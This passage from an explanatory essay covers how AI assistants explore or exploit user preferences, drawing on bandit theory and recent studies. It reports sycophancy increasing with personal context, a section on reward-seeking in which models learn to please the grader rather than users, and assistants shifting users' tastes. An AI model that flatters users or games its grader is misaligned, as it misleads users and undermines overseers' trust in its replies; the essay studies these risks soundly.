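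With a shorter horizon, sticking to the first guess is the better policy, even though the guess may be wrong. Memory can then preserve the mistake, because a stored note such as "prefers gentle feedback" shapes every later conversation, and gentle replies provide no evidence of how the user would respond to blunt ones.

Users' messages are far more informative than their ratings, since a single message such as "be blunt with me" can settle how blunt the assistant should be. How well an assistant adapts to one person therefore depends on how well the model uses the evidence in the conversation, and on whether it looks for more when there is little.

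### How models choose between options in a conversation

Researchers test whether a model explores by describing a bandit problem in the prompt, listing the choices and rewards so far, and asking the model what to choose next. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) used five buttons, one of which gave a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%. With a plain prompt, GPT-4 permanently stopped choosing the best button in over 60% of runs. Across many prompts and three models, only one combination led to reliable exploration: GPT-4 with a hint to explore, a summary of each button's average reward, and room to reason step by step. GPT-4 did not explore reliably when the summary was removed.

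Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, found a similar weakness in Google's Gemma 2 models. Given 20 options and 50 rounds, even the largest model tried only 45% of the options. When asked to calculate UCB scores before each choice, that model correctly identified the option with the highest score 87% of the time. In those cases, it chose that option only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it chose the best option it had already tried. Making the model try every option once at the start helped most, and it then did almost as well as UCB. Reinforcement learning on bandit problems also helped, especially with a bonus for untried options.

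Newer models still commit early. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had models delegate arithmetic questions to one of two helpers, who were right 60% and 50% of the time. GPT-4, GPT-5 and a small Qwen model often picked one helper within a few rounds and stayed with it for the rest of the 50, although GPT-5 varied its choices somewhat more. Fifty rounds are too few to tell 60% from 50% reliably, so some wrong choices were inevitable. A further test with rates of 60% and 40% is more informative because the gap is wider. The Qwen model ended up favouring the worse helper in half of its runs, no better than chance. Giving it the UCB formula cut this to 23%, and giving it the calculated scores cut it to zero.

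Longer reasoning improves how models interpret evidence more than how they gather it. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) measured the two skills separately. Players had four buttons, one of which showed red 90% of the time and the others 50%, and had to identify the 90% button after 2 to 15 presses. Extended reasoning reduced the losses from misreading evidence by 10.9 percentage points, but reduced the losses from pressing the wrong buttons by only 3.0. Several models matched or beat people at drawing conclusions, but every model was worse than people at choosing which buttons to press. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) reports that reasoning models mentioned exploring in 92% of their traces, but how strongly they stated that intention did not predict how new or rare their choices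 were.

An assistant starts with assumptions about what a particular user will like, which it wouldn't have about meaningless buttons. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested the effect of such assumptions on choices among three options, including a version in which the model recommended clothes to a user whose tastes and climate the prompt described. Models did well with little exploration when the most plausible item was the best. When it was the worst, Qwen3-32B had 86% of the maximum possible regret, OLMo 3.1 32B had 91% and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had 56%, compared with 15% for UCB1, an algorithm that doesn't use the options' names. Each language model's figure comes from only ten runs, but the differences are large.

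The models also explored much less after a positive reward than after a negative one, even when a better option was available. A user who politely accepts a mediocre suggestion may therefore keep an assistant from trying anything else.

Recent models can err in the other direction too. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) simulated a protein laboratory with 60 noisy measurements, each of which could test a new candidate or re-test an old one. On a synthetic problem, two simple scripted strategies used 24% and 38% of their measurements for re-tests. Opus 4.7 used 75% and GPT-6.1 Sol 44%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro used only 14% and often made its final choice based on a single measurement of that candidate. All five models tested made worse final choices than the scripts. On one real protein dataset, Sol's average choice was slightly better than any script's, though the difference was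 uncertain.

The three models that re-tested most did so less when given a list of untried candidates, but a summary of their own results made little difference. They apparently had trouble generating new candidates, which is a different problem from the one GPT-4 had in 2024. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (2025), however, found language models good at proposing, from a large range of options, a short list that an ordinary bandit algorithm can then test.

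### Acting on an outdated preference

These experiments have explicit rewards and repeated choices, which most conversations lack. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (Dey, Das and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting closer to everyday use of memory. In one example, a user tells the assistant that she likes savoury food. Her later talk of trying nearby bakeries makes that preference uncertain, and it is revised when she eventually reveals a new taste for sweet things.

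The researchers showed people 500 dialogues in five languages, and three annotators chose their preferred reply for each:

| What the reply does | Established | Uncertain | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on the remembered preference | 90.4% | 8.5% | 6.2% |
| Asks for missing information | 2.4% | 27.0% | 20.0% |
| Checks whether the preference still holds | 2.0% | 28.4% | 24.6% |
| Offers options without committing | 4.0% | 26.6% | 23.0% |
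| Updates to the new preference | 1.2% | 9.5% | 26.2% |

The study then tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7, on conversations with synthetic users. The models mainly acted on the remembered preference in 83% of replies when that preference was established, 59% when it was uncertain and 52% when the user had revised it. GPT-5.4 did best, but its main strategy was still unsuitable in 38% of cases where the preference was uncertain.

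The models were better at recognising a suitable reply than at writing one. When a user's preferences were uncertain, they picked a suitable reply from four options 82% of the time but wrote one only 37% of the time. Two of the four options were suitable, so guessing would score 50%. Correcting for guesses lowers the 82% to about 65%, still well above 37%. The models followed a strategy on 95% of turns when the researchers told them which one to use, so their difficulty is in choosing to ask or check.

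The scoring counts only the dominant strategy in each reply, so it may overstate the failure. In many replies where the assistant acted on an uncertain preference, it also asked a question or hedged. Still, the results are good evidence that assistants act on outdated guesses about what users want. Extra instructions, examples and step-by-step reasoning did not reliably fix the problem. Training that rewarded the strategies people had chosen helped more. With unfamiliar personas and conversational styles, the shortfall in user acceptance was a third smaller than with standard fine-tuning.

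### Why personal context makes assistants more agreeable

Memory can also increase sycophancy. In another experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages, each written for a particular synthetic user and designed to invite unwarranted agreement. They varied only what came before the message, and each conversation was about 32,000 tokens long. The table shows the change in inappropriate agreement compared with no personal context.

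| Context before the message | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| One-paragraph profile of the same user | +6.97 |
| The same profile, followed by that user's conversation | +3.53 |
| The same profile, followed by a technical conversation | +2.42 |
| Personal conversation without a profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Another user's profile | little change |
| Technical conversation alone | −1.45 |

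A matching profile raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points in GPT-4o Mini. Personal conversation raised it even when the conversation came from a different user.

This could be premature exploitation, in which the model infers from the profile that the user wants agreement and never tests the inference. The difference between matching and mismatched profiles fits this explanation, but a matching profile may also make a dubious claim look more reasonable, because the researchers wrote each message to suit its user. Another user's conversation also had an effect, which suggests the model responds to personal talk more generally. But the model had no reason to think the conversation was someone else's, so it may have drawn a wrong conclusion about the user from it.

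The messages also differed in how open the user seemed to disagreement. Without personal context, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of the least open messages and 14.0% of the most open ones. After a conversation from the same user, the rates were 34.3% and 16.8%. The rate barely rose for the least open messages, where the increase should have been larger if the models had used the conversation to identify people who wanted agreement. This suggests a general shift towards agreement, but the differences are small and the comparison covers conversations, not profiles.

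The experiment can't settle the matter because each model gave only one reply and couldn't learn from the user's reaction. A better test would continue the conversation with users who welcome correction, and make the assistant correct them a few times. If the assistant then became more candid, it had been acting on an untested guess that the user wanted agreement. If it stayed agreeable even though users approved of the corrections, it would be responding to personal context in general. Users who reward flattery, as raters in the wider population sometimes do, would confirm the guess, so more exploration would not help.

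### Asking instead of guessing

Trying an unfamiliar style risks giving the user a worse answer. Asking the user which style they prefer can provide the same information without that risk. In bandit terms, asking is an extra arm that earns no reward itself but helps show which of the other arms to choose.

An assistant that knows nothing else about the grieving users can suit 60% of them with the secular reply. If it first asks whether they would like the reply to reflect their faith, and they answer accurately, it can give all of them a suitable reply. Asking therefore gains 0.4 suitable replies per user on average, and is worthwhile if that gain outweighs the interruption. If the answer remains useful for ten replies, the gain is 4. If the assistant is already 95% sure what the user wants, the gain on a single reply is only 0.05. People's choices in the experiment by Dey and colleagues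 follow this pattern, with 27% preferring a question when the preference was uncertain but only 2.4% when it was established.

The assistant also has to think of the right question. Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, tested this with a simulated customer-service problem. GPT-4o had 20 turns and could use each one to ask a question or propose a solution. They implemented a form of Thompson sampling with three calls to the model. One call draws a possible cause from a written list of beliefs, another acts as if that cause were correct, and a third updates the list after the customer responds.

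When GPT-4o wrote the initial list by itself, it sometimes left out the true cause, and the method had no built-in way to recover. When the researchers made sure the list included the true cause, without marking it as correct, the method did far better than other designs. The coverage problem therefore also arises within a single conversation. Asking an open-ended question can help, because the user may name something that was not on the list.

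Models seldom ask clarifying questions by default, so several groups train them to do it. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) describes a method that simulates users' answers to possible questions, scores each question by the accuracy of the final reply it leads to, and uses DPO to teach the model to ask only when necessary.

*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) examines how to learn a new user's preferences with a fixed number of questions. Its method first learns from other people's data which preferences tend to occur together, then updates its estimate of the new user's preferences after each answer. For example, if people who want rigorous proofs also tend to want precise definitions, an answer about one is evidence about the other. The paper shows that learning which questions to ask using only a reward at the end of the conversation can require exponentially many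 examples. In an extreme case, if only one sequence of five questions from a list of 20 earned the reward, random trials would find it once in 3.2 million attempts on average.

Other work trains models to infer preferences without asking. *Training LLMs with Reinforcement Learning for Intent-Aware Personalized Question Answering* (2026) rewards a model for inferring a user's unstated intent from a single question and penalises answers that resemble generic ones. Across six models, this improved results by about 7.5% on average over the strongest alternative. Better inference reduces the need for exploration, but the model still acts on an unchecked guess. The penalty on generic answers also discourages a cautious reply when that guess is weak.

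Cursor's Composer learned to ask questions to avoid penalties for risky edits, so a reward for asking needs to depend on what the answer contributes. Asking users what they want also doesn't remove the incentive for sycophancy, because a user may sincerely ask for candour and still rate flattering replies higher.

### When users are still learning what they like

Asking a user what they want helps little if they don't know. Someone who has had one bad experience with blunt feedback may say they prefer gentle feedback, even though they would come to value bluntness if they tried it again.

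*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models this situation. In each round, a person requests an option, and a robot sees the request and decides which option to provide. The person then experiences the reward, which the robot never sees. If the person already knows what they like and only makes occasional mistakes, the robot can keep its expected total regret finite by providing whatever they have requested most often.

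The same rule can fail with a person who is still learning. Like the greedy learners in the hot stove example, a user might give up on candid replies after one disappointment and request agreeable ones from then on, even though candid replies would satisfy them more often. An assistant that follows the most frequent request soon provides only agreeable replies. Its record of the user's choices looks like strong evidence that they prefer such replies, but almost all of those choices result from one bad candid reply.

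Chan and colleagues prove that a robot can prevent this by occasionally providing every option, less and less often over time, and otherwise providing the one the person has requested most. The proof assumes that the person requests the option with the best average so far more often than any other. The robot's trials give the person experience that a greedy person would not seek out, and their later requests reflect that experience. In the good strategies the researchers computed for helping a person who is still learning, the robot tended to explore on the person's behalf, then watch what they requested, and then exploit what it had learned.

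People who learn well alone are not necessarily the easiest to help. Someone who repeats a choice after every success and switches after every failure never settles on the best option. But when each result is either a success or a failure, a robot helping them can infer from their requests exactly how the last choice turned out. With the right robot, the pair can do as well as the best learner that sees the rewards directly. Similarly, a user who complains freely may be easier for an AI assistant to serve than one who quietly settles for an adequate style.

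An assistant could explore on the user's behalf by occasionally placing a candid answer beside the agreeable one the user asked for. This makes the reply longer but lets the user compare the two.

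## What the bandit model leaves out

In the basic bandit problem, a rating of one arm gives no information about the others, the reward arrives at once, and each arm's average reward never changes. With assistants, a rating of one reply can change thousands of others, advice can turn out badly weeks after the user praised it, and people's tastes may shift with what they read. Connections between replies can make exploration more or less necessary. Delays and changing tastes can mislead a learner even when its ratings are accurate.

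### What one rating reveals about other replies

Suppose the developers of the assistant in the candour example know that the approval rates for candid and agreeable replies add up to 130%. A greedy learner that gives only agreeable replies soon estimates their approval rate at 60%. It can then infer that the rate for candid replies is 70%, and it switches to them without having tried another candid reply.

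Now suppose the developers know instead that agreeable replies have 60% approval and that candid ones have either 70% or 50%. Ratings of agreeable replies no longer help them tell which rate is correct for candid replies, because the approval rate for agreeable replies is 60% in both cases.

Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, prove that this difference decides whether greedy learning works, for any finite set of possible reward functions. They call the misleading possibility a *decoy*. Its favourite arm is really inferior, but it predicts that arm's reward correctly:

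f_decoy(decoy arm) = f_true(decoy arm) < f_true(best arm).

If the true reward function has no decoy, the greedy learner's regret grows at most logarithmically. If there is a decoy and the learner starts with a single trial of each arm, it has some chance of choosing the decoy arm forever.

The theorem guarantees only a tiny chance of failure. Its lower bound has the form exp(−C · K/Γ²), where K is the number of arms, Γ is the smallest gap that separates the decoy from any other possibility, and C is an unspecified constant. In the second example, K is 2 and Γ is 0.2, so with C = 1 the bound is e⁻⁵⁰. The actual risk is at least 51%. In 30% of runs, the first candid reply scores 0, which is closer to 50% than to 70%, so the learner adopts the decoy. In another 21%, the first candid reply succeeds and the second fails, so the average is 50% and the learner again adopts the decoy. This learner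 already treats the 60% success rate of agreeable replies as settled, so bad ratings for those replies don't correct its mistake, as they could for a learner that knew nothing about the rates.

Most structures that researchers study have decoys. In a linear bandit, each arm's reward is a weighted sum of its features, and Slivkins and colleagues show that greedy learning fails for almost all such problems. For instance, if approval depends on how warm and how honest a reply is, a learner that gives only warm, dishonest replies never learns how much honesty affects approval.

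Varied prompts can help greedy learning, as earlier results on linear contextual bandits showed, but only if they vary in enough ways. They help much less if the only assumption is that similar prompts have similar rewards, in which case greedy learning again fails for almost all problems. Slivkins and colleagues add that where it succeeds, the problem is so easy that any reasonable algorithm would succeed too.

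The prediction for an assistant therefore depends on how far its reward model generalises and whether it generalises correctly, because the theorems assume that the true reward function is among those the learner considers. The theorems also count a learner as failing if it fails for even one amount of starting data, but an assistant whose reward model starts from a large and varied set of comparisons may already have ruled out most decoys.

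### Traits that spread without being rewarded

Connections between replies affect the policy too. When training makes well-rated replies more common, it also makes their other traits more common, whether or not anyone rewards those traits. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, call this *trait hitchhiking* and describe it with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how natural selection changes the average of a trait. For a trait that one can see in the reply itself, the equation is

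change in the trait's average level = Cov(ω, s).

Here s is how strongly a reply shows the trait, and ω is the reply's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The covariance is positive if replies that show the trait more strongly tend to have a higher ω.

Suppose that training rewards only correct answers, and that users are usually right. One step might then change an assistant's replies like this:

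| Reply | Before | ω | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the user, correct | 40% | 1.2 | 48% |
| Agrees with the user, wrong | 10% | 0.7 | 7% |
| Disagrees, correct | 20% | 1.2 | 24% |
| Disagrees, wrong | 30% | 0.7 | 21% |

Agreement rises from 50% to 55%, although the reward never mentions it.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. They used a form of GRPO to train it on multiple-choice arithmetic, such as (36 + 22) × 6. Each prompt included a remark that another person had suggested one of the four answers. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The share of suggestions that were correct varied across runs, from 10% to 90%. The researchers then tested the models on 512 questions with wrong suggestions, and measured how much more often a model chose a wrong answer when someone had suggested it.

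When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, models ended up following almost every wrong suggestion. Soubki and colleagues estimated the Price equation from sampled replies, and their estimate closely tracked the rise in this behavior.

Following a suggestion that is right half the time earns an average reward of 0.5, compared with 0.25 for guessing and 1 for doing the sum correctly. More exploration could help if the model sometimes does the sum but too rarely for training to reinforce it. If the model can't do the sums, following the suggestion is the best policy available, and the model won't find a better one by exploring more.

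The softmax gradient favours responses that are already common. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) extends this rule to whole kinds of behaviour trained with GRPO, whose growth depends partly on how common they already are. Across 318 training runs, the report finds that starting frequency and reward advantage together predict a behaviour's growth better than starting frequency alone.

A shared mechanism can also help a model learn a rare behaviour. The earlier estimates of how many trials an assistant needs treated each kind of reply separately, but successes on different subjects may add up. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studies models learning to switch to another action after their own failures, under many different rules. Each success under any rule strengthens the same switching mechanism. With too few successes, the model keeps its original habit. Above a threshold,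 it learns to switch under all the rules. If tactful corrections worked the same way, one success on each of 50 subjects could count as 50 successes towards the same behaviour. That is a guess, because the experiments used an artificial world. The researchers also looked at OLMo 3, but it didn't play whole games reliably enough for them to train it.

### Varied training and the strategy of pleasing the grader

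Varied prompts protect a greedy learner from getting stuck in a linear contextual bandit, but in a language model they may also favour an unwelcome general strategy. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) presents a mathematical framework for the pressures that make traits more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. One such strategy is *reward-seeking*, in which a model reasons about what will earn a high score and then does that.

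Some arithmetic shows why variety could have this effect. Suppose training consists of 1,000 updates, spread evenly over several kinds of task. Each kind has useful habits that help nowhere else, while working out what the grader wants helps on every task. With 10 kinds of task, each set of specialized habits gets 100 updates, but all 1,000 can strengthen the general strategy. Increasing the number of kinds to 100 leaves only 10 updates for each set of habits, while the general strategy can still gain from all 1,000.

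*Physics of RL*, an earlier essay by people connected to Apollo Research, analyses this with a toy model. Each response either involves reasoning about reward or doesn't, and the model gets better at whichever it practises. On a single task, reward-seeking becomes dominant if it starts out more effective and task-specific habits don't improve too fast, or if it improves quickly enough to overtake them. Adding tasks helps reward-seeking as long as the skill carries over between tasks at least as well as those habits do. With enough variety in the tasks, it can then become dominant even if it is very rare at first.

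The essay describes several of its own assumptions as unrealistic. For example, it assumes that getting better at a task in the ordinary way does not improve the reward-seeking version of the same skill. One reader objected that if reward-seeking depends on ordinary skill anyway, there is no reason for training to favor the extra reasoning. Another pointed out that some general strategies, such as arithmetic, are not suspect.

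The evidence so far is mixed. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Apollo Research and OpenAI taught versions of OpenAI's o3 model that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Versions from later in training followed the grader more. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same approach to versions of Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect. The two models were trained differently, so the results don't contradict each other, but they are evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning automatically produces reward-seeking. The prediction is about the range of tasks, which neither experiment varied.

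For an assistant that learns from user ratings, the general strategy would be to work out what each person wants to hear. This strategy applies to business plans, poems and medical worries, whereas a good correction requires knowledge of the subject. If the prediction holds, collecting feedback on more subjects could both improve the reward model's estimates and make the assistant more sycophantic.

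Exploration may also affect which motivations an assistant learns. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that a reward can only act on the motivations that a model tries out. It defines motivations as high-level features that lie between the model's inputs and the features that determine its words. Two assistants might write the same friendly reply, one through a process that tracks the user's interests and the other through a process that tracks the likely rating. A reward for the reply strengthens whichever process produced it. A bandit learner counts how often each style appears, and those counts would not reveal the difference.

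### When the bad result comes a month later

Suppose users show the assistant a business plan and return a month later. On the first visit, they approve of 80% of agreeable replies and 60% of candid ones. After agreeable advice, 70% of users return with a failed plan. After candid advice, only 20% do, because the others have fixed or dropped theirs. On the second visit, users whose plan failed approve of 30% of replies and everyone else approves of 90%, whether the replies are agreeable or candid.

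Approval on the second visit is therefore 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 48% after agreeable advice and 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 78% after candid advice. If γ is the weight that the developers place on the second visit, then

value of agreeing = 0.80 + γ × 0.48

value of candour = 0.60 + γ × 0.78.

If both visits count equally, candour scores 1.38 and agreement scores 1.28. Agreement scores higher if the second visit counts for less than two-thirds as much as the first.

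A contextual bandit cannot represent this problem because, in that model, choices have no effect on later contexts. It would correctly learn that agreement works better with people who bring plans and that people with failed plans give low ratings, but it could not learn that its own earlier replies had produced so many failed plans.

More exploration alone doesn't help. If a learner gives candid advice to a random tenth of users, it just estimates the 60% more precisely. The developers have to connect the two visits and add the second rating to the reward for the first reply. They still need to explore then, because they can't estimate the later effect of candid advice without giving some. About 40 users for each style would be enough to tell 48% from 78%, but the results would take a month. The one-week A/B tests that Nie and colleagues usually ran would end before anyone's plan had failed.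 Cursor's programming model would go through more than a hundred updates during that month.

Even a linked second rating can mislead if unhappy users stay away. Suppose only one in five users whose plans failed return, while everyone else does. Average approval among returning users is then 71% after agreeable advice and 87% after candid advice. With the two ratings weighted equally, agreeable advice now appears better, by 1.51 to 1.47, because the people it harmed most are largely missing from the data. Counting each absence as a failure would correct this in the example, but real users also stop visiting because they got what they needed.

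In real conversations, it is harder to tell which reply led to a later result. Someone who receives 20 replies a day has received 600 after a month, and any of them might have contributed. Assigning each user one style for a month would be more practical than varying single replies. Each arm would then be a month of one style, and even a product with millions of users could test only a few styles at once.

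Candour may not do better even over a month. The three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues found no reversal in its favour. A later reward makes a difference only if later outcomes favour candour and either users notice this or some other measure captures it.

### When exposure changes what people like

A learner that waits a month for its reward can change the user during that time. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues at DeepMind, 2019) models what happens when recommendations influence tastes. In the model, a user has an interest μ in each item and clicks on it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−μ)). Clicking on the item raises the interest by a small amount δ, and seeing it without clicking lowers the interest by δ.

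Small differences in taste then grow by themselves. With δ = 0.01, a user who starts with a 73% chance of clicking on an item tends to click more often than not, so their interest tends to rise. After about 500 showings, their chance of clicking is typically above 99%, while that of a user who started at 27% is typically below 1%.

Jiang and colleagues call a user's interests *degenerate* if they drift without limit from where they started. They prove that this happens under mild conditions when a system keeps showing the same item. The conditions are roughly that high interest has some chance of rising further and low interest has some chance of falling further. They therefore treat the drift as a property of the user, which the recommender can only speed up or slow down.

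They simulated 5,000 rounds in which a system showed five of 100 items and the user clicked on any number of them. Each item had its own δ, and for about half the items δ was negative, so that clicking on them reduced interest. These are the five systems, from fastest drift to slowest:

| System | How it chooses items |
|---|---|
| Optimal oracle | Knows which items increase interest fastest |
| Oracle | Knows the user's current interests and shows the top five |
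| Thompson sampling | Draws from its beliefs about each item |
| UCB | Adds a bonus for items it has seldom shown |
| Random | Ignores the user's interests |

Every system except the random one soon narrowed both what it showed and what the user liked to about five items. UCB and Thompson sampling explore enough to solve the textbook bandit problem, but here they only slowed the drift. Accuracy sped it up, and the two systems with perfect information caused the fastest drift.

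Adding a little noise to the oracle's choices also made the drift worse. The oracle normally keeps showing the items that the user liked best at the start, but the noise led it to items whose appeal grew faster, and it then kept showing those. Larger amounts of noise slowed the drift.

Steadily adding new items was the best protection against drift. If the pool grows more slowly than the number of showings, the average item gets more and more exposure, and its appeal has time to drift far from where it started. In simulations of 10,000 rounds, UCB and random choice nearly stopped the drift when the pool grew with the square root of time. With Thompson sampling, the pool had to grow in direct proportion to time, and the two oracles caused drift even at that rate.

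This is a different problem from getting stuck. In the candour example, forced trials of candid replies showed that the learner had underrated them. But if a month of agreeable replies has increased users' taste for agreement, forced trials will show that users now prefer it. The learner's estimates are then correct, and its regret is zero measured against what users currently want. The formula for regret compares each choice with μ(best arm), and it doesn't cover the case where the choices themselves determine which arm is best.

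These results describe simulated users whose interests have no limit and shift by the same amount each time. Jiang and colleagues also treat items as independent and note that nobody observes interests directly. They report that studies of real platforms disagree with each other. One found that the films people saw on MovieLens, a recommendation site, became less varied over time. Research on Facebook found that people's own choices mattered more than the ranking algorithm, and several studies of online news found little sign of a filter bubble.

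### Google's experiments with exploration

Google has measured the benefit of exploration on one of the largest short-video platforms. Su, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Long-Term Value of Exploration* that an ordinary A/B test understates this benefit. Suppose one group of users sees more unfamiliar videos and discovers some good ones. The system then recommends these to the other group as well, so both groups benefit from the discoveries, but only the first has to sit through the extra unfamiliar videos that turn out to be bad.

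The researchers therefore divided the videos as well as the users. For example, 5% of users would see only one 5% of the videos, and another 5% of users would see only a different 5%. The system reserved some places for new and little-watched videos in only one of the groups. Once a video had received enough positive reactions, it was no longer eligible for those places. In the exploring group, 119% more videos went on to receive over 100 positive reactions within a week than in the other group. Over three months, about 50% more videos passed each of the higher thresholds, from ten thousand reactions to ten million.

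A four-week test then examined whether a larger supply of videos matters to users. Both groups had the same recommender, but for each user in one group it hid a random set of videos, which stayed hidden throughout. In that group, the number of *satisfied daily active users*, which Google estimates with a model trained on satisfaction surveys, fell significantly. The loss grew over the four weeks and was larger when more videos were hidden.

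This test reduced the supply of videos without switching off exploration, so the two experiments support the value of exploration only when taken together. Combining them assumes that the videos found through exploration are about as valuable as the random ones Google hid. Su and colleagues offer some evidence for this, since the spread of popularity among popular videos was much the same in the exploring group as in the other group. They also warn that the benefit of a larger supply may level off.

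In a further test, closer to the textbook remedy, Su and colleagues changed the ranking system to use a form of Thompson sampling for six weeks on 0.3% of traffic. The number of satisfied daily users rose steadily compared with the usual system, and users reacted positively to 1.25% more topics. This was an ordinary A/B test, so it probably missed part of the benefit. Su and colleagues suggest that users discovered new interests or liked fresher videos. Only the first explanation would be evidence that exploration counteracts narrowing.

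More recent work at Google suggests that it matters which users a system tests new items on. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem*, added a filter that stops the system from testing a new video on people unlikely to enjoy it. The filter blocks the video if a user's predicted satisfaction is more than two standard deviations below the video's average so far. A video that has satisfied 6 of its first 10 viewers could still be shown to anyone with a predicted satisfaction above roughly 31%. Once it has satisfied 60 of 100, the cut-off rises to about 50%, because the average is more certain with more viewers.

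In a live test, the filter reduced exploratory showings by 20%, while the supply of videos that the main system could recommend grew by 10%. Users were also more satisfied with the new videos they saw. The hot stove effect arises here because a video shown to the wrong audience gets poor ratings and may never reach the right one. Fewer, better-chosen trials reduced this effect. An assistant might similarly try a candid style first with users who have asked for criticism, but it would still have to find out how other users respond.

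### From ranking videos to writing replies

The leak between test groups also occurs with AI assistants, in almost the same form. If a tenth of users receive more varied replies, and their ratings train the next version of the assistant, everyone gets the improved version, so comparing the groups during the test shows only the downside of exploration. A company that judged exploration by ordinary A/B tests would tend to reject it, even if it helped in the long run. To measure the benefit, developers would have to train two versions separately, each on its own group's feedback, and compare them after several rounds.

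Assistants differ more from video recommenders in their supply of new material. A video stays the same item each time it is shown, so its ratings accumulate, and creators upload new videos without any effort from the recommender. Su and colleagues also found that creators in the exploring group produced more successful videos over time. An assistant has no such creators. It can produce an unlimited number of different texts, but the coverage experiments showed that sampling more of them mostly yields new wordings of the same few ideas. The nearest equivalent to a growing pool of videos would be new kinds of reply, which could come from negatively correlated sampling, new training data or human writers.

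Users have more control over an assistant than over a video feed, because they can ask for another kind of answer, while a feed mostly has to infer what they want from what they watch. But an assistant's style appears in every reply, whatever the subject. At 20 replies a day, a user would reach the 500 showings in the earlier calculation after 25 days. Nobody has shown that taste for a style responds to exposure as Jiang and colleagues assume. If it does, an assistant that uses one style everywhere would shift tastes faster than a feed with many topics to choose from.

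### Users and assistants that shape each other

Suppose 55% of users prefer agreeable replies and 45% prefer candid ones. At η = 10, with a reference model that uses both styles equally often, the best policy gives agreeable replies 88% of the time. Now suppose users get used to what they receive, so that between training rounds the percentage who prefer agreeable replies moves a tenth of the way towards the percentage of agreeable replies the assistant gives. After one round, 58% of users prefer agreeable replies, and the next version gives them 97% of the time. After ten rounds, 84% of users prefer them.

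The learner in this example knows the preferences exactly at every round, so exploration could not improve its estimates. The loop occurs because the objective exaggerates the majority's preference and users then adapt to the exaggeration. An objective that produced the two styles in proportion to demand would keep both figures at 55%. The one-tenth shift is invented, and without it preferences would stay at 55% however one-sided the replies became.

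*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes a loop of this kind for beliefs. Models learn what people believe from data, reinforce it in their replies, and then learn from what people write afterwards. The paper argues that this entrenches existing beliefs, reduces their diversity and may lock in false ones. Its evidence comes from simulations in which language models stand in for people, and from records of real conversations with GPT models. In those conversations, diversity dropped suddenly after the release of new versions and stayed lower.

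The drops are consistent with the hypothesis, but they have other possible explanations. A new version may attract different users or be useful for a narrower set of tasks, such as programming, which would make conversations more alike without anyone changing their mind. A sudden drop also doesn't quite fit slow mutual influence, unless each release passes on the influence that has built up since the last one. A simulation with a single shared model leaves out people's friends, books and rival assistants.

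In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll and colleagues ask what an assistant should aim for if its actions can change what people want. They extend the standard model of sequential decisions so that a person's reward function can change, partly in response to the AI system. They show that methods that assume fixed preferences can reward a system for influencing people in ways those people would not want.

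It is hard to say whether an assistant should follow a user's present standards or the standards the user will have later. Suppose a user now approves of 70% of candid replies and 60% of agreeable ones, but after a month of agreeable replies would approve of 50% and 90%. The assistant should be candid by the user's present standards but agreeable by the later ones. Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of what the assistant should aim for, and find that each one either permits some unwelcome influence or is too cautious to be useful.

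Caution about influencing users has a drawback, because much influence is welcome. A good teacher changes what students enjoy. The user in the assistive bandit who gave up on blunt feedback after one bad experience is better off for trying it again. But to an observer, that user's change of mind may look the same as one produced by flattery. Asking people afterwards whether they are glad of the change doesn't fully separate the two cases, since successful flattery would also leave them glad.

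In the business-plan example, the reward has to cover the following month, or the assistant will favor flattery. But a system that plans a month ahead can also increase its reward by making users easier to please. Carroll and colleagues find that the choice of time horizon can help reduce unwanted influence, but only partly. Simulations by Jiang and colleagues also suggest that a short horizon doesn't prevent such influence, since even the ordinary oracle, which considered only the user's current interests, changed them.

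An experiment could show whether such drift happens with assistants. Developers would randomly assign users to a candid or an agreeable assistant for a few months, then give everyone the same mixture of replies to rate. If preferences are fixed, both groups should rate candid replies alike, so lower ratings from the group used to agreement would mean that exposure had changed what people want. Detecting a difference between 70% and 65% approval would take about 1,400 users in each group, with one rating per user. The study by Ibrahim and colleagues can't settle this, because each person kept the same assistant. Users of the sycophantic assistant felt increasingly understood, but that could reflect either a change in taste or more time with the assistant.
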